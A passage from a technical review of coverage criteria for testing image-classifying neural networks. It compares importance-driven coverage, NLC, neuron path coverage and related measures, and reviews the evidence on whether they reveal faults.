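Coverage also depends on the layer. On LeNet-4 with four neurons, the original test set covered 33.9% of the combinations in the first convolutional layer, 81.6% in the second and 86.0% in the fully connected layer. Adding images with noise on relevant pixels raised these figures by 2.0, 2.4 and 4.0 points. Gerasimou and colleagues say the increase with depth confirms that deeper layers extract more meaningful features. But differences in the number of clusters could also cause it. Four neurons have 16 combinations if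 each has two clusters and 81 if each has three, and the same images will usually cover a larger share of 16 combinations than of 81. The layer experiment also has no control with noise on random pixels, so it cannot show that deeper layers respond more to relevant pixels in particular.

### The dispute over coverage and faults

Coverage is useful mainly if test sets with higher coverage reveal more faults. Several studies have found little evidence of this for the older measures. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) correlated seven coverage measures with the number of faults, using six network-dataset pairs and five test set sizes. Significant positive correlations were rare among the 210 combinations, and no measure showed them consistently.

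*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examined whether networks with high coverage are harder to fool. Neuron coverage correlated weakly and negatively with one standard robustness score (between −0.16 and −0.29), so higher coverage went with slightly lower robustness. Whether a test set finds faults is a separate question, since a thorough test set can have high coverage on a fragile network.

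In 2020, Yan, Tao and colleagues compared two ways of generating images that a network gets wrong. A coverage-driven method alters images and keeps those that raise coverage, while a gradient-based method changes pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. The coverage-driven method was less effective at finding defects and at making networks more robust. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated and extended their experiments, and confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones.

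Defenders of coverage reply that the variety of errors matters as well as their number. Xie and colleagues argue that attacks usually produce similar adversarial examples from a given image, whereas testing for coverage could produce errors of different kinds. A developer can learn more from a few distinct errors than from many variations of one. Yan and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable view of coverage when they revised their study in 2023. They found that measures based on individual neurons' states complement other kinds of coverage, and identified situations in which each is useful.

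*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, still lists the link between coverage and the goals of testing among the field's unsolved problems.

### Coverage without clusters

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, blame the poor correlations on treating each neuron as an independent unit and reducing its continuous output to a few states. Their alternative, neural coverage or NLC, measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary and how they vary together. For a layer with m neurons, it is

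NLC = (1/m²) × Σᵢⱼ |cov(i, j)|

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of neurons i and j over the test images. Yuan and colleagues report that NLC correlates strongly with a test set's diversity and its capacity to reveal errors.

In January 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues disputed both NLC and the evidence for it in a critical review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They show that adding test images can lower NLC. If a layer has one neuron, NLC is the variance of that neuron's activations. Two images with activations of +10 and −10 give an NLC of 100, and adding two more with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set tests at least as much.

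Yuan and colleagues proposed counting new images only when they raise the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the images. Starting with +5 and −5 gives 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5. Starting with +10 and −10 gives 100, and the other two images are not counted. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

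Importance-driven coverage has none of these three faults. It counts combinations, so adding images cannot lower it, their order does not matter, and it cannot exceed 100%. But it loses detail in the way Yuan and colleagues object to, because it counts two images in the same cluster as identical however much their activations differ. It partly answers their other objection, because a combination records what several neurons do together. The review by Kim and colleagues did not examine importance-driven coverage. Gerasimou and colleagues abbreviate their measure as "IDC", but in the review "IDC" stands for Input Domain Coverage, which measures how well test images cover combinations of features that a separate model extracts from the images.

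Kim and colleagues also reject the evaluation of NLC, which was based on the assumption that a more diverse test set must have higher coverage. They argue that coverage and diversity are different. The same objection applies to the assumption behind the noise experiment on DeepImportance, that images with noise on relevant pixels should score higher.

### Later measures based on important neurons

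Xie and colleagues propose neuron path coverage, a measure that extends the idea from one layer to all layers. For each image, it ranks the neurons within each layer by relevance and keeps the top ones until their relevances add up to more than a fraction α of the logit. If the logit is 10, α is 0.8 and a layer's relevances are 5, 4, 2 and −1, it keeps the first two neurons, whose relevances add up to 9. The neurons kept across all layers form the image's critical decision path.

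The method then groups the paths of training images within each class and merges each group into one typical path. The structural version of the measure compares a test image's path with each typical path of the predicted class, layer by layer. It divides the number of neurons in both paths by the number in at least one of them. For example, the sets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} share two of four neurons, so their similarity is 0.5. The measure splits the range of possible similarities into small intervals. Coverage is the share of these intervals, over all layers and typical paths, that contain a similarity from the test set. A second version compares activations instead.

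Xie and colleagues checked the paths by setting neurons to zero in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. Disabling the neurons on the paths, an average of 17.9% of each layer, changed every prediction, while disabling all the other neurons changed only 0.1% of predictions. This contrast is partly expected, because many of the other neurons were probably inactive on the image or supported other classes. The study also did not test random groups of the same size, and disabling about 10% of filters at random had been enough to ruin Inception-v3.

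A second check is more convincing because it compares groups of equal size. Xie and colleagues split each layer's path neurons into fifths by relevance and disabled one fifth at a time:

| Network | Predictions changed, most relevant fifth | Predictions changed, least relevant fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, MNIST | 99.1% | 49.0% |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 9.1% | 0.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 97.9% | 22.6% |
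| AlexNet, SVHN | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 73.2% | 6.2% |

Disrupting the most relevant neurons did more damage in every network, which is good evidence that relevance is a useful way to rank neurons for a single image. It is weaker evidence for a DeepImportance ranking, which uses one list of neurons for all images.

Guo, Tao and Huang (2024), in *Neuron importance-aware coverage analysis for deep neural network testing*, also select neurons by their cumulative contribution over the training set, but they score each test image by how much the behaviour of those neurons differs from that in training. Kim and colleagues describe the score as an estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality, which reflects how quickly the number of nearby training examples grows with distance from the test image. Scores for single images are easier to check than coverage, because one can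 see whether the high-scoring images are the ones the network gets wrong. Guo, Tao and Huang report that, in the best case, their score was 14.7% more accurate at identifying such images than earlier scores of this kind.

Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2024), in *DeepKnowledge*, also measure coverage of cluster combinations but choose the neurons differently. They look at which images activate a neuron most, first in the training data and then in data of a different kind, and favour neurons for which this pattern changes little. They report improvements of up to 10 percentage points over other coverage measures in detecting adversarial attacks. If neurons chosen without relevance propagation work as well or better, the coverage measure's success is weak evidence for any particular importance score.

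### An outside test of importance-driven coverage

Xie and colleagues also tested importance-driven coverage. Their test is not fully independent because they were promoting a rival measure, though they had no part in developing importance-driven coverage. They rewrote the method for different software and warn that their version may not match the original exactly. They used the 12 most important neurons of the penultimate layer.

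In their first experiment, they replaced 1% to 10% of 1,000 test images with images the network misclassified, some natural and some adversarial. Keeping the number of images the same makes this a fairer test than adding adversarial images to a complete test set. Importance-driven coverage often rose with the share of misclassified images, but less steadily than neuron path coverage. Its rise was uneven for natural errors on AlexNet and for adversarial images on three of the five networks.

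Their second experiment measured whether coverage is higher when a network's predictions are spread evenly over the classes. The measure of evenness, output impartiality, is 0 if all predictions fall in one class and 1 if every class gets the same number. Xie and colleagues generated between 48 and 171 altered test sets for each of four networks and correlated coverage with impartiality. These are the average correlations for sets of two sizes:

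| Coverage measure | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| Importance-driven coverage | 0.298 | 0.227 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | −0.274 | 0.534 |
| Neuron path coverage, structural version | 0.612 | 0.871 |

The correlations behind these averages varied widely between networks. With 500 images, the correlation for importance-driven coverage was 0.931 on AlexNet but −0.707 on the small MNIST network. On the MNIST network, test sets with predictions concentrated in a few classes tended to have higher coverage. Importance-driven coverage was much faster, though. It took 1 to 13 seconds for 1,000 images, not counting preparation on training data, while the structural version of neuron path coverage took 9 to 120 seconds.

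A test set can produce an even spread of predictions without finding faults, so the second experiment leaves the main question unanswered. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Gerasimou and colleagues measured coverage with random neurons in place of the important ones. A neutral test would draw many test sets of equal size, count the distinct faults each reveals, and correlate the counts with coverage. It would then repeat the calculation with random neurons from the same layer, in groups with the same number of combinations. If coverage of random neurons predicted faults equally well, the importance ranking would add nothing to the measure.
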